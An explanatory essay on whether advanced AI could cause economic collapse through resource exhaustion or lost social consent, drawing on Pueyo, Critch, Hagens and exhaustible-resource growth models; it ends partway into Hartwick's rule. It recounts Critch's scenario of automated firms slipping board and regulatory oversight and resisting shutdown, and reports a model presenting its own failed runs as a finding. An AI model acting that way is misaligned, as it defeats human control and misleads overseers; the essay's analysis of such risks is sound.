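# Could advanced AI cause economic collapse through resource exhaustion or loss of social consent?

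## What economic collapse would mean and how AI might cause it

Economic collapse is a large and lasting fall in an economy's total output, together with a loss of its ability to organise production. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that an economy run largely by machines could bring this on itself. It could grow so fast that it exhausts the energy, minerals, water or land it depends on, or it could reduce people's incomes or living conditions so much that they stop cooperating with the arrangements that keep production going. Both ideas are much older than AI. Scholars have long used the loss of natural resources and conflict between classes to explain the fall of past societies, as Roman (2023) describes in a review, *Theories and Models*. AI adds the prospect of faster growth and of an economy that can do without most people's work.

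### Definitions of collapse

The usual starting point is the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) described collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here includes specialised occupations, central administration, the rule of law and trade. In the longer passage reprinted in Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on ‘Collapse’* (2021), Tainter counts a level as established only if a society has held it, or been building towards it, for more than one or two generations. An AI boom that burst after ten years and left the economy where it had started would therefore not count as a collapse.

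Complexity is hard to measure, and *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse* (Cumming and Peterson, 2017) leaves it out of its definition of collapse, setting four conditions instead. The system must lose the features that defined it, and the loss must be substantial, happen fast (for human societies, in less than about 25 years), and last longer than a generation. These conditions exclude many events that people call collapse. Detroit lost some 60% of its population, but over about sixty years, which is too slow. In the financial crash of 2008, imports and exports fell by over 10% in more than 90% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but trade recovered within a few years.

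Cumming and Peterson illustrate "substantial" with examples but give no single figure for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could do civilisation lasting harm, sets no figure either. It says that anyone assessing a collapse should name the functions at stake, measure their loss and state what would count as restoring them.

Other definitions focus on output or welfare. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Cumming and Peterson cite, called collapse a drop in productivity out of proportion to the shock that caused it. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo (2024) define it as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. They point out that the colonial empires of the twentieth century collapsed by the complexity standard, and that most people would celebrate this.

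Output is the natural measure of an economy, but it doesn't measure who gets the goods, and with AI that drawback becomes serious.

### Recession, ceiling, collapse and dispossession

An imaginary country produces 100 units of goods and services a year, and ordinary households receive 60 of them as wages, pensions and benefits.

If output starts at 100, it drops to 95 in a recession and is back at 100 two years later. At a ceiling, output climbs to 150 and stays there because the available land or energy allows no more, but nobody has to become poorer. In a collapse, output falls to 40 within fifteen years and is still near 40 a generation later. In human dispossession, output rises to 400 while the income of ordinary households falls from 60 to 15, so most people can buy only a quarter of what they once bought.

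Real cases can be hard to classify. Hinesight's *Collapse the comforting and the scary*, a discussion of the collapse researcher Luke Kemp's work, lists the Great Depression of the 1930s as an economic collapse. But American output regained its 1929 level before the decade ended, so by the stricter test the Depression was a very severe recession.

Most of the dispute about AI depends on the difference between collapse and dispossession. Someone who predicts that AI will wreck the economy and someone who predicts a historic boom may be describing the same future, one looking at wages and the other at total output. A dispossessed country would not count as collapsed under Tainter's definition, since its organisation would, if anything, have grown more elaborate. The answer is less clear under the definition that Steel and his colleagues propose. If a country's machines could feed everyone but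 don't, one could argue either way about whether it has lost its "collective capacity" to meet basic needs.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. A forecast that wages will fall to almost nothing is evidence for dispossession. It is evidence for collapse only if output must fall too. Output might fall because nobody is left to buy it, but not if governments, other firms and the owners of machines spend enough to replace the lost customers. The remedies also differ, because a government can tax and share out an output of 400, while a collapse leaves less to share. The two outcomes can still occur together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes collapse from the loss of human power and notes that a society might recover from a collapse but remain permanently disempowered.

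### How much of the work AI does in 2026

In a machine-run economy, machines do nearly all the work and make most decisions about production and investment. No country is near this, though the gap has been shrinking quickly for work that people do alone at a computer.

The best public measure of that is the Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. AI systems attempt 240 jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, taking 29 hours on average, and human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the test began in October 2025, the best system managed 2.5% of the jobs. On 10 November 2026, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed 41.3%, about twice the score of the runner-up. But Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*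 states that the test excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and projects that need long-term evaluation. The result therefore means that AI can do a good deal less than 41% of remote work, and far less than 41% of all work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argued that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks given are already well defined and self-contained.

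Tests inside a workplace gave similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI gave leading systems some of its own regular tasks and graded them as it would grade staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would still have rejected their work or sent it back. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, set a limit too low, which left 22% of its runs unable to return an answer, and then presented those failures as a finding. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because a model now usually gets it right first time, and it has partly automated that step in its daily work. Hong (2026) tested newer systems in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the standard for an employee.

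AI is further behind in physical work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots struggle in unstructured surroundings, though self-driving vehicles are the notable exception. Robots do better in factories. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success.

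A fully machine-run economy is therefore still hypothetical. It is hard to tell from these numbers how far off such an economy is, given that the record on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8% as recently as July.

### Two routes to collapse

AI could cause economic collapse through resource exhaustion in four steps. First, capable machines would make the economy grow faster. Second, faster growth would use energy, metals, water and land more quickly, and the electricity demand of data centres is an early sign of this. Third, new supplies, substitutes or limits on use would come too late. Fourth, output would fall because a resource had become too scarce or too costly to support it.

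The faster an economy grows, the less time there is to replace a resource before it runs out. Suppose a mineral deposit would last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the deposit lasts about 47 years. If use grows by 30% a year, roughly what economists mean by explosive growth, it lasts about 13. Finding a second deposit of the same size adds about 19 years in the slower case and less than three in the faster one. If a substitute takes ten years to develop and build, people have about 37 years to notice the problem and start work in the slower case, but only about three in the faster one.

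Critics dispute the calculation's assumptions that resource use grows as fast as output and that nobody changes course. Rising prices give people a reason to economise long before a deposit runs out. Roman objects on similar grounds to depletion as an explanation of past collapses. He argues that societies develop administration, labour and inventions largely to cope with shortages, so scarcity by itself explains little. He also sets out the argument as two feedback loops. In the first, which he takes from Thomas Malthus, more people eat more food, and the shortage then checks their numbers. In the second, which comes from the economist Ester Boserup, more people invent more ways of growing food. A machine-run economy would strengthen both loops, since more machines would use more resources but could also do more research into replacing them, and whether it overshot its resources would depend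 on which loop ran faster.

The consent route starts when people lose income to machines or bear burdens such as higher electricity prices or a noisy industrial site next door. They withdraw cooperation by striking, evading taxes, voting for bans, opposing building permits or turning to sabotage. Institutions that depend on cooperation, such as tax offices, courts, ports and police forces, then begin to fail, and production fails with them. A country that can no longer collect taxes or enforce contracts is much closer to collapse than one where a town has refused a data centre, which only moves the project elsewhere.

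*Self-organized Collapse of Societies* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) presents a very simple mathematical model that couples economic growth to social reactions, and finds that this coupling alone can produce a variety of collapse patterns. The result shows that the causal chain is coherent, but it is weak evidence about any actual country because the model contains no classes, governments or other specific social structure. Roman's doubt also applies here, since nearly every society has class conflict and most of the time doesn't collapse.

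Automation gives people the most reason to withdraw consent, but it may also weaken the effect of doing so. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. As machines do more of the work, people can stop less of it by staying at home, and they have to rely more on law, permits, votes or force.

The routes can also make each other worse. Shortages raise prices and anger people, who may then block the mine or power line that would have relieved the shortage.

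### Inputs, substitutes and shared resources

One of the basic tools economists use to discuss these chains is the production function, a formula that gives output from the inputs used. A bakery turns ovens (capital), bakers (labour), and flour and electricity (resources) into bread. Economists can describe a whole economy the same way, as Y = F(K, L, R), where Y is output and K, L and R are capital, labour and resources. AI in effect allows capital to do the work of labour, but that doesn't allow capital to replace resources, so a bakery with robot bakers still needs flour.

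How far one input can stand in for another is the elasticity of substitution. It measures by what percentage firms change the proportions in which they use two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity, ovens and flour a very low one. The number 1 is the dividing line. Leave labour aside and suppose the elasticity between capital and a resource is 0.5, with both equally important. Output is then

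Y = 2KR / (K + R).

With 100 units of each input, output is 100. If the resource falls to 10 units, output can never reach 20, however many machines the economy builds. That limit stays the same if the supply of the resource holds steady, but if the supply keeps shrinking, the limit falls too and output must eventually fall. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(K × R), and 1,000 units of capital with 10 of the resource still give an output of 100. More capital can then, in theory, always make up for less of the resource. With an elasticity above 1, the economy can in principle do without the resource altogether.

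Whether supply shrinks depends partly on whether the resource is a stock or a flow. Oil and copper ore are stocks, so what people extract this year is no longer in the ground next year. Sunlight is a flow. It arrives at a certain rate however much people used yesterday, so an economy living on it may reach a limit but cannot use up the supply in advance. Fish and forests lie in between, since people can live on the yearly growth or deplete the stock that produces it. The distinction is less clear in practice, because capturing sunlight takes panels, and panels take metals.

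Ownership also affects how quickly a resource runs out. An owner who expects scarcity has a reason to save some of the resource for later. Under open access, anyone may take the resource and nobody can reserve it, so that reason disappears even when everyone can see the shortage coming. For example, a fishing crew that leaves fish in the sea to breed only leaves more for other crews to catch, so each crew catches what it can, even though all of them would prefer the fish to last.

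Different kinds of evidence bear on different links in the two chains. Growth models can show whether output would fall under given assumptions about substitution and technical progress, but not whether those assumptions are true. Simulations of overshoot add delays and can indicate how late a response has to be for output to fall rather than level off. Physical calculations and measurements can establish how much energy and material is available and how fast their use is growing. Past collapses show how real societies responded to scarcity, though none of those societies had machines capable of research. Studies of unrest can show which losses lead people to rebel and how often institutions then give way. The opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026 can show whether people have begun to withdraw consent, but we would need further evidence to show that production would fall as a result.

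## Arguments that a machine-run economy would exhaust its resources

A shortage destroys an economy only if people or machines keep drawing on the resource until it can no longer support production. Nobody gains from that in the end, so anyone who predicts it has to explain why a machine-run economy wouldn't stop in time. The usual explanation is that a firm or country that held back would lose ground to competitors that didn't.

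### Pueyo's thought experiment

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo develops this argument in detail in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). Most warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, concern machines that pursue the wrong goals. Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved that problem and that the machines serve the market perfectly. He also assumes that the machines have almost unlimited technical skill and that governments support markets but otherwise leave them alone. He then asks which firms would outcompete the others.

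He starts from a claim made by several schools of economics, that firms in capitalist markets tend to grow as fast as they can. They grow largely out of retained earnings, the income they keep after paying everyone else. Firms that keep more expand faster and crowd out the rest, in a process like natural selection, whether or not any manager or programmer set growth as a goal. For all the firms in an economy taken together, Pueyo writes

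RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g.

RE is retained earnings. F is the production function, whose inputs are natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes the intelligent machines. The subscript E is the state of the environment, which affects how much firms get from the same inputs, as when a drought cuts a harvest. Firms then subtract wages (w for each unit of labour), dividends and interest paid to households (i for each unit of capital), wear on their equipment (δ) and net taxes (g).

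Suppose firms produce 100 units a year. They pay 55 in wages, 15 to owners and lenders and 10 in taxes, and lose 12 to wear, so they retain 8. Now suppose machines replace all the workers, payments to owners and lenders stop, and taxes fall to 5. Firms now retain 83, although output hasn't changed. Households have lost the 70 units they used to receive.

Pueyo gives a reason for each of these cuts. Wages fall to zero if machines do everything more cheaply. He thinks some human work might survive, because machines need scarce minerals while human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles. But competition would then push wages down to what workers need to stay alive. Dividends shrink because a firm that pays them has less to reinvest than a firm with no human owners. Pueyo compares people who live on these profits to parasites. Parasites in nature often die young and persist only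 by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do. Taxes fall to the level that firms and governments agree is necessary to keep markets running.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that in a vastly richer economy even a tiny share of output would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what the share can buy. If a household's income doubles while machines bidding for farmland and energy push food prices up tenfold, the household can buy only a fifth as much food as before. He cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as an example of people competing with other users for crops.

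Pueyo treats energy as the most important limit. With enough energy and very advanced technology, firms could recover minerals that earlier use had scattered and make substitutes for overused plants and animals. Superintelligence might provide the energy, perhaps through nuclear fusion, but he warns that "this bonus could be exhausted soon" if growth accelerates. Simple arithmetic supports this warning if energy use grows as fast as output. A tenfold increase in usable energy would cover about 78 years of growth at 3% a year, but less than nine years at 30%.

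Waste heat is another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *To Infinity and Beyond!* (Naudé, 2026) cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, after 400 years it would release enough heat to boil the Earth's surface, even if every source were clean. At 30% a year, energy use would grow by the same factor in about 35 years. Better efficiency might not delay this by much if, as Pueyo expects, firms spend what they save on further growth.

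An economy that reaches such a limit may level off. Pueyo doesn't claim that output must fall. He thinks GDP could keep rising through trade in online services, and he says nobody knows how a damaged environment would affect a superintelligent economy. He also doubts that maximizing each firm's growth would maximize the whole economy's growth, because firms that pay no wages or dividends can sell only to one another. His argument therefore implies human dispossession, but it implies economic collapse only if the environment deteriorates enough to reduce output, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

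### Companies that can do without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes a similar scenario with a more ordinary beginning. Companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it do the managers' jobs, because companies that refuse fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Critch calls this group the "production web". Robots can build almost anything these firms want, so the group no longer depends on outside companies.

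People benefit from this for a long time. The companies sell them goods at very low prices, and workers who lose their jobs receive generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time people understand that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, nobody can shut the factories down because they are too well defended and too many people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

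Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the details hardly matter. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand regular reports from the companies, and banks automate quickly enough to keep up. But countries with looser rules attract the business, and stricter countries relax theirs to compete. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler soon rejoins them. He argues that redesigning or closing a single company would likewise change little unless the competitive pressure on all companies eased.

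This scenario is the most extreme form of human dispossession, since everyone dies, but it isn't economic collapse. The machines can do without the resources that run out, so production could continue after everyone had died. The order of events also affects social consent, because people would have little reason to object while goods were cheap and plentiful, and later they would lack the power to do so.

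### The economic alignment problem

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is an economic problem as well as a technical one, because an economy that pursues growth at the expense of wellbeing and the environment will probably produce AI systems that do the same. They credit Pueyo with an early warning of this kind and add evidence that economic growth has been hard to achieve without more environmental damage. They conclude that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment, because the scale of production would probably outweigh any gain in efficiency.

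Their main proposal for the goals of AI is satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one objective to an extreme. They would take the needs and limits from the "Doughnut", a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people require, such as food, health and education, and its outer ring marks limits on environmental damage. A system told to maximise GDP might clear a forest because the timber and farmland were worth more than the standing trees. A system told to satisfice would have to leave the forest alone if clearing it crossed an outer limit, however much income that gave up.

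It is less clear that a national goal of growth would become a machine's goal. O'Neill and colleagues write that developers in a growth-oriented economy "would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth", but they present no experiment in which a system picks up such a goal from the economy around it. Pueyo's mechanism doesn't depend on this, since in his account selection among firms produces the drive for growth, whatever goals the machines are trained to pursue. Selection would also be a problem for satisficing, because a firm whose software stopped at "enough" would lose business to rivals whose software didn't, unless some rule bound them all. O'Neill and colleagues partly answer this by proposing to turn the leading AI companies into non-profit bodies, or to develop advanced AI in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

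They warn of inequality, environmental collapse and possible human extinction, but they don't forecast that scarcity will reduce output. Of the five possible paths they chart for world GDP per person up to 2050, four show different amounts of growth and the fifth is human extinction, which they take from a book about machines that escape human control. They also observe that current economic models of AI focus on automating labour and leave out AI's environmental effects, so nobody has yet quantified their central worry.

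### Hagens's superorganism

One version of the argument does not depend on advanced AI. Nate Hagens's *Economics for the future* (2020) describes the global economy as already a "superorganism", a group whose collective behaviour governs what its members do, as in an ant colony. Hagens argues that since farming began, societies have organised themselves around producing a surplus, first of grain and now of money, and that those that captured more energy have outcompeted the others. In his view, nobody controls the resulting economy. He calculates that if it keeps growing at 3% a year, people will use as much energy and material in the next 30 years or so as in the previous 10,000.

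The surplus depends on replacing human effort with cheap fuel. Hagens estimates that a barrel of oil can do about as much work as a labourer does in four and a half years, even after allowing for people's greater efficiency at turning energy into work. In his dairy farm example, milking one cow by hand takes 120 hours a year, while a fully automated system takes 12 hours but uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That is a bargain at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but industries built on this exchange, such as airlines and cement, can become unprofitable if energy prices double or treble.

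Hagens expects growth to end in what he calls the Great Simplification, an unplanned reduction in the size and complexity of civilisation. Of these arguments, his has the least to do with AI, but it most plainly predicts a fall in total output, because production itself requires the resource he expects to become scarce. Critch's companies, by contrast, deplete things that only people need. AI would mainly hasten the outcome Hagens describes, by replacing more human effort with machines that run on electricity. The prediction is weaker if other sources can replace fossil fuels at a similar cost, because sunlight and wind don't run out with use.

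### How strongly competition selects for growth

Pueyo and Critch both assume that competition removes any firm that gives up a little growth for the sake of people. Arithmetic suggests that this would happen slowly. Suppose two firms each earn 30% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, and the other gives 5% of its earnings to people. After twenty years the second firm is about a fifth smaller than the first, but it is still 150 times its original size, so supporting people need not put a firm out of business in an economy that productive.

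Relative size matters more when firms bid for something in fixed supply. A richer firm can outbid a poorer one for a river or farmland, and if such resources are essential to growth, a firm that is slightly behind can fall further behind. The selection argument is therefore strongest for scarce land, water and energy sites, and weakest for goods that firms can produce in any quantity.

Firms can also grow by borrowing or selling shares. Lenders and shareholders expect a return, so a firm that refuses to pay them gives up a source of growth. Pueyo's firms without owners would have the advantage only once firms could finance everything themselves.

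Recent experience counts against the idea that markets by themselves select for maximum growth through ever fiercer competition. Naudé's *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* (2023) reports that average growth in Western Europe has slowed since the 1950s and 1960s to rates last seen in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The share of entrepreneurs in the American workforce fell from 7.8% in 1985 to 3.9% in 2014. Large firms have gained ground in many industries and often innovate to protect the markets they already have. These trends are weaker evidence about a machine-run economy, because Naudé attributes the slowdown partly to falling research productivity, which capable machines might reverse.

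In his 2026 paper, Naudé describes another reason growth might be hard to stop. The economist Hans Christoph Binswanger argued that a capitalist economy must either grow or shrink. Firms borrow to invest and must later sell enough to repay their lenders with interest, which they can do only if customers have more to spend. But if firms invest in machines that cut the wage bill, they also cut their customers' incomes. On this account, people's loss of income threatens output because goods go unsold. The firms Pueyo describes avoid this problem by buying from one another, building machines that build more machines. Whether dispossession would lead to collapse therefore depends a good deal on who buys what firms produce.

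Competition between countries may be harder to escape than competition between firms, because no government stands above countries. In Critch's story, this competition eventually defeats every regulator. But governments have sometimes agreed on limits that cost their industries money, as they did in 1987 for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Pueyo himself thinks societies could change what competition rewards. He recommends the "common good balance sheet", a public score of each firm's social and environmental record that customers, lenders and governments would use to choose which firms to deal with. A firm that paid good wages and used few resources would then grow faster than one that did neither. He warns, though, that such changes might come too late if governments first hand too many decisions to markets and software.

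### Ownership, prices and law

The owner of a mine, forest or farm normally loses money by ruining it, which is a serious objection to the idea that machines or their owners would blindly destroy what they depend on. But as the mathematician Colin Clark showed, an owner may profit from stripping a slow-growing forest or fishery and putting the money into something that grows faster. A higher return on machines strengthens that incentive.

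Ownership gives even less protection to things that only people need. If most people have no income, a river may be worth more to its owner for cooling a factory than for supplying clean drinking water. The owner would then gain by supplying the factory instead of people who can't pay. People who own the river can refuse to sell, so it matters a great deal whether ordinary households keep land, water rights and shares, and whether courts still enforce their claims.

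The production web's owners need drinking water too, so if its machines obeyed them, they could order the machines to protect the supply. Critch's story therefore depends on owners losing control. That could happen without any dramatic malfunction if each board let its software act without board review because waiting for review made the company slower than its rivals. A board might want all companies to slow down but be unwilling to go first. Giving up control this way is plausible for routine decisions but harder to believe for the water supply, where the owners would notice the damage and have strong reasons to cooperate.

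Rising prices help conserve resources that someone owns, and Harold Hotelling worked out in 1931 how those prices should rise over time. But scarce resources go to whoever can pay the most, which in a machine-run economy may be machines. Rising prices would help prevent a fall in total output, but they would not prevent people from being dispossessed.

Neither prices nor ownership protects an open-access resource. Private owners or governments control most ore deposits, oilfields and farmland, but nobody owns the atmosphere or the fish of the high seas, and in many places anyone with a well can pump the groundwater beneath it. Suppose one of 100 equal firms can gain 10 units by polluting the air, which does 100 units of damage shared equally among them. The firm's own share of the damage is 1, so it pollutes. If every firm does the same, each gains 10 and loses 100. In Pueyo's equation this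 damage appears in E, the state of the environment, but the equation includes no charge to the firm that causes it. The climate is the clearest real example. Oxygen, which Critch lists, is also open to all, but it is so abundant that burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use only a small part of it.

A machine-run economy might manage these shared resources better than people have. If one owner held all 100 firms, it would bear the whole cost of the pollution and so would stop polluting. Pueyo accepts that automated firms could cooperate on shared problems such as resource limits, but he adds that they would do so for their own growth and would have no reason to set resources aside for people. Such cooperation would make collapse less likely but would not change the danger of people being dispossessed.

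Law can protect both output and people if governments can enforce it. Water permits, pollution limits and land-use rules apply to a company however low its prices are. Critch overlooks these rules when he argues that courts would find no fault with the automated companies because competition law, which in the United States relies on a "consumer welfare standard", gives little basis for action against firms that supply cheap goods. His stronger argument is that countries may weaken such rules to attract business.

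Among legal tools, O'Neill and colleagues favour resource caps and Pigouvian taxes, which charge users for the harm they cause to others. For AI, a cap could limit the electricity that data centres use or set a "compute budget", a maximum amount of computation. Under a cap of 100 units of electricity, machines that become twice as efficient can produce twice as much, but total use still cannot exceed 100. A tax lets users decide how much to use, so a charge that deters a firm this year may not deter it next year, when its machines earn 30% more. In a very fast-growing economy, the government would have to keep raising the tax.

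If a cap on resource use holds, it prevents overshoot, and output can still rise as far as efficiency allows. The difficulty is covering every country and resource. If one country limits its data centres, companies can build them in another, and a cap on electricity does not limit water or land use. Caps also protect people's share only if the rules specify who may use what remains.

### Whether technology would get there first

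Optimists expect AI to prevent exhaustion by finding substitutes before supplies fail, and they can cite earlier warnings that proved wrong. Naudé (2023), in *Melancholy Hues*, recalls that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the following decade. Instead, deaths from famine fell from around 50 per 100,000 people in the 1960s to about 0.5 in the 2010s. Expanding trade and synthetic fertiliser were two of the reasons. Nineteenth-century farmers had relied on manure and guano, seabird droppings that countries fought wars over. Between 1908 and 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. By one estimate, this fertiliser supported 48% of the world's population in 2008.

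This optimism rests on the theory that people can combine ideas in almost endless ways. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that about a hundred chemical elements allow more than 94 million recipes with four ingredients, and more recipes with ten ingredients than there have been seconds since the Big Bang. In the past, a society that wanted more researchers had to feed a larger population. AI could do the research without a larger population, but it would need more electricity.

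The number of possible recipes doesn't show how many are useful or how quickly anyone will find them. Naudé's own papers cite an estimate that the productivity of American research has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. Once a substitute is discovered, someone must still build the factories, mines and power lines it requires. A large plant might take three years to build, and at 30% annual growth the economy would more than double in that time. If AI speeds up research much more than construction, shortages could begin before a known substitute can be produced. Robots might speed up construction, but making them would also use materials.

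Naudé has taken different positions on this question. *We Already Live in a Degrowth World* describes two possible futures, one in which the economy collapses and one in which AI brings growth of more than 30% a year and gives people the means to end poverty and repair the environment. He also argues that slow growth won't prevent ecological overshoot, because stagnant economies produce too few of the inventions needed to avoid it. But he calls the AI boom closer to science fiction than fact, and warns that AI could threaten humanity or speed up environmental damage. In *Melancholy Hues*, published the same month, he concludes that neither cleaner growth nor a planned reduction of the economy will prevent overshoot. He treats collapse as inevitable and suggests managing it so that a different kind of growth can follow.

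By 2026 Naudé had become more sceptical of technology. He now criticises growth theory for assuming that producers can always swap one resource for another and paying too little attention to energy. "Infinite growth is a fairy tale," he writes. That is a sound objection to endless growth, but it does not show whether the economy would level off or shrink.

AI may also not speed up growth enough for any of this to matter. An article for the OECD's AI policy website, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion*, calls such an explosion unlikely and says that growth could even stagnate with AI. It suggests studying AI as a "homeostatic regulator" that would keep economic activity within limits. Without explosive growth, Pueyo's argument that relief from scarcity would be brief is much weaker. Hagens's slower version still stands because it relies on decades of ordinary growth.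 A growth model by Gries and Naudé, in *Economics for a Safe Operating Space*, counts against that version. In their model, each person keeps a minimum level of physical consumption while the economy's total use of materials declines. The result doesn't depend on optimistic assumptions about technology, but the economy must eventually run entirely on renewable energy and materials to sustain that consumption.

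## Growth models with exhaustible resources

Economists have long studied how fast owners will sell an exhaustible resource, and since the 1970s they have also studied whether an economy can keep growing as the resource runs out. Their models give an exact condition under which growth can continue despite depletion. With typical parameter values, an economy easily meets this condition, but only if machines and knowledge can keep replacing the resource without limit. Most of the debate about these models is over that assumption.

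### Hotelling's rule

The theory starts from Harold Hotelling's 1931 paper, which treats a mineral in the ground as an asset. The owner can sell it now and lend out the money, or keep it and hope for a better price. At an interest rate of 10%, waiting pays better only if the price, after extraction costs, will rise by more than 10% over the year. Under Hotelling's rule, this net price rises at exactly the rate of interest, because only then are owners content to sell some of the mineral now and keep the rest.

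Suppose owners have 100 tonnes of a metal that costs nothing to extract, and they must sell all of it over this year and next. Each year's price is 100 minus the number of tonnes sold that year, and the interest rate is 10%. If they sold 50 tonnes each year, the price would be 50 both times, and owners who waited would lose a year's interest. Some owners therefore sell sooner, which lowers this year's price and raises next year's. This continues until they sell 52.4 tonnes this year at a price of 47.6, and 47.6 tonnes next year at a price of 52.4, which is 10% higher and so makes up for the lost interest.

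At an interest rate of 30%, owners would sell 56.5 tonnes in the first year. A machine-run economy in which capital earned 30% a year would therefore use up its minerals sooner, even if every deposit had an owner who foresaw the shortage. But the price would also rise by 30% a year, almost fourteenfold in ten years, which would give buyers a strong reason to look for substitutes.

Real prices haven't followed this path. Owners don't know how much is left, and new discoveries and cheaper mining keep pushing prices back down. climatechange.ie's *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics of natural resources* describes a survey of Hotelling's archives that found he hadn't designed the rule to study energy markets. The rule is better at explaining why owners hold back part of a scarce resource than at forecasting the price of oil.

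### The models of 1974

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a computer simulation of the world economy, warned that growth would end in collapse. The economist Robert Solow said that he had been "suckered into reading" it and had decided to find out what economic theory could say about exhaustible resources. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, traces a whole branch of growth theory back to this episode. In 1974 Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and the pair Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal all published models in the same issue of one journal. A standard version of their production function is

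Y = A K^α L^β R^γ, with α + β + γ = 1.

R is the amount of the resource the economy uses each year, and A is the level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. If γ, the exponent on R, is 0.05, a 1% cut in the resource reduces output by about 0.05%, and in a competitive market the resource's owners receive 5% of all income. The elasticity of substitution here is exactly 1, so more machines can always make up for less of the resource.

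Now suppose people use a constant share u of the remaining stock each year. The stock never quite reaches zero, but the amount they use falls by u every year. Technology improves at a rate g and population grows at a rate n. Output then grows at

g + α × (growth of capital) + βn − γu.

If people save a constant share of output, capital in the long run grows as fast as output does. Setting the two growth rates equal and subtracting population growth gives

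growth of output per person = (g − γ(n + u)) / (1 − α).

The formula divides by 1 − α because better technology raises output, which allows more investment in machines, which raise output again. Population growth reduces output per person because more people share the same resource.

With α = 0.3, γ = 0.05, a depletion rate of 2%, no population growth and technical progress of 1% a year, growth per person is (1 − 0.05 × 2) / 0.7, or about 1.3% a year. Without depletion it would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4%. After a century, people are about 3.6 times as rich as they were at the start, compared with 4.1 times without depletion.

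That looks like a small effect for running down an essential resource. Growth would stop only if the depletion rate reached 20% a year, and even with no technical progress, a depletion rate of 2% would reduce output per person by only about 0.14% a year. The effect is small because the formula relies on strong assumptions. After the same century, the economy uses only about 13% as much of the resource each year as it did at the start, so each tonne has to support 27 times as much output.

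Solow, Stiglitz, and Dasgupta and Heal used models of this kind to study different questions. In *Intergenerational equity and exhaustible resources*, the working paper behind his article, Solow (1973) asked whether every generation could consume the same amount forever, assuming a constant population and no technical progress. Couix explains that this is possible if and only if capital's exponent is larger than the resource's.

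The reason is easiest to see if capital grows by the same amount every year. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, an economy that doubles its machines can produce the same output with a sixty-fourth of the resource. Yearly use then falls so fast that a finite stock lasts forever. If the two exponents were equal, doubling the machines would only halve the resource needed. Yearly use would be 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and because the sum of these terms grows without limit, any finite stock would eventually run out.

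Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, added a growing population and improving technology. Consumption per person can hold steady if the rate of technical progress, divided by natural resources' share of output, is greater than the rate of population growth. In the worked example, this ratio is 20% a year, far above any population growth on record. Stiglitz named three forces that can offset a limited resource: technical change, the replacement of resources by machines, and returns to scale (the gains from producing in larger quantities).

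Dasgupta and Heal asked what a society would choose if it discounted the future, giving less weight to people's welfare the later they lived. Without technical progress, its consumption eventually falls towards zero at any positive discount rate, even though it could have kept consumption constant forever. Output can therefore decline even if nobody misjudged the size of the stock, because earlier generations preferred to consume more. Stiglitz found that with technical progress, consumption per person keeps growing in the long run if g/γ exceeds the discount rate.

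### Hartwick's rule

In 1977 John Hartwick showed that to stay on Solow's path of constant consumption, a society must invest all its income from exhaustible resources, after extraction costs, in machines, buildings and other capital that people can produce.

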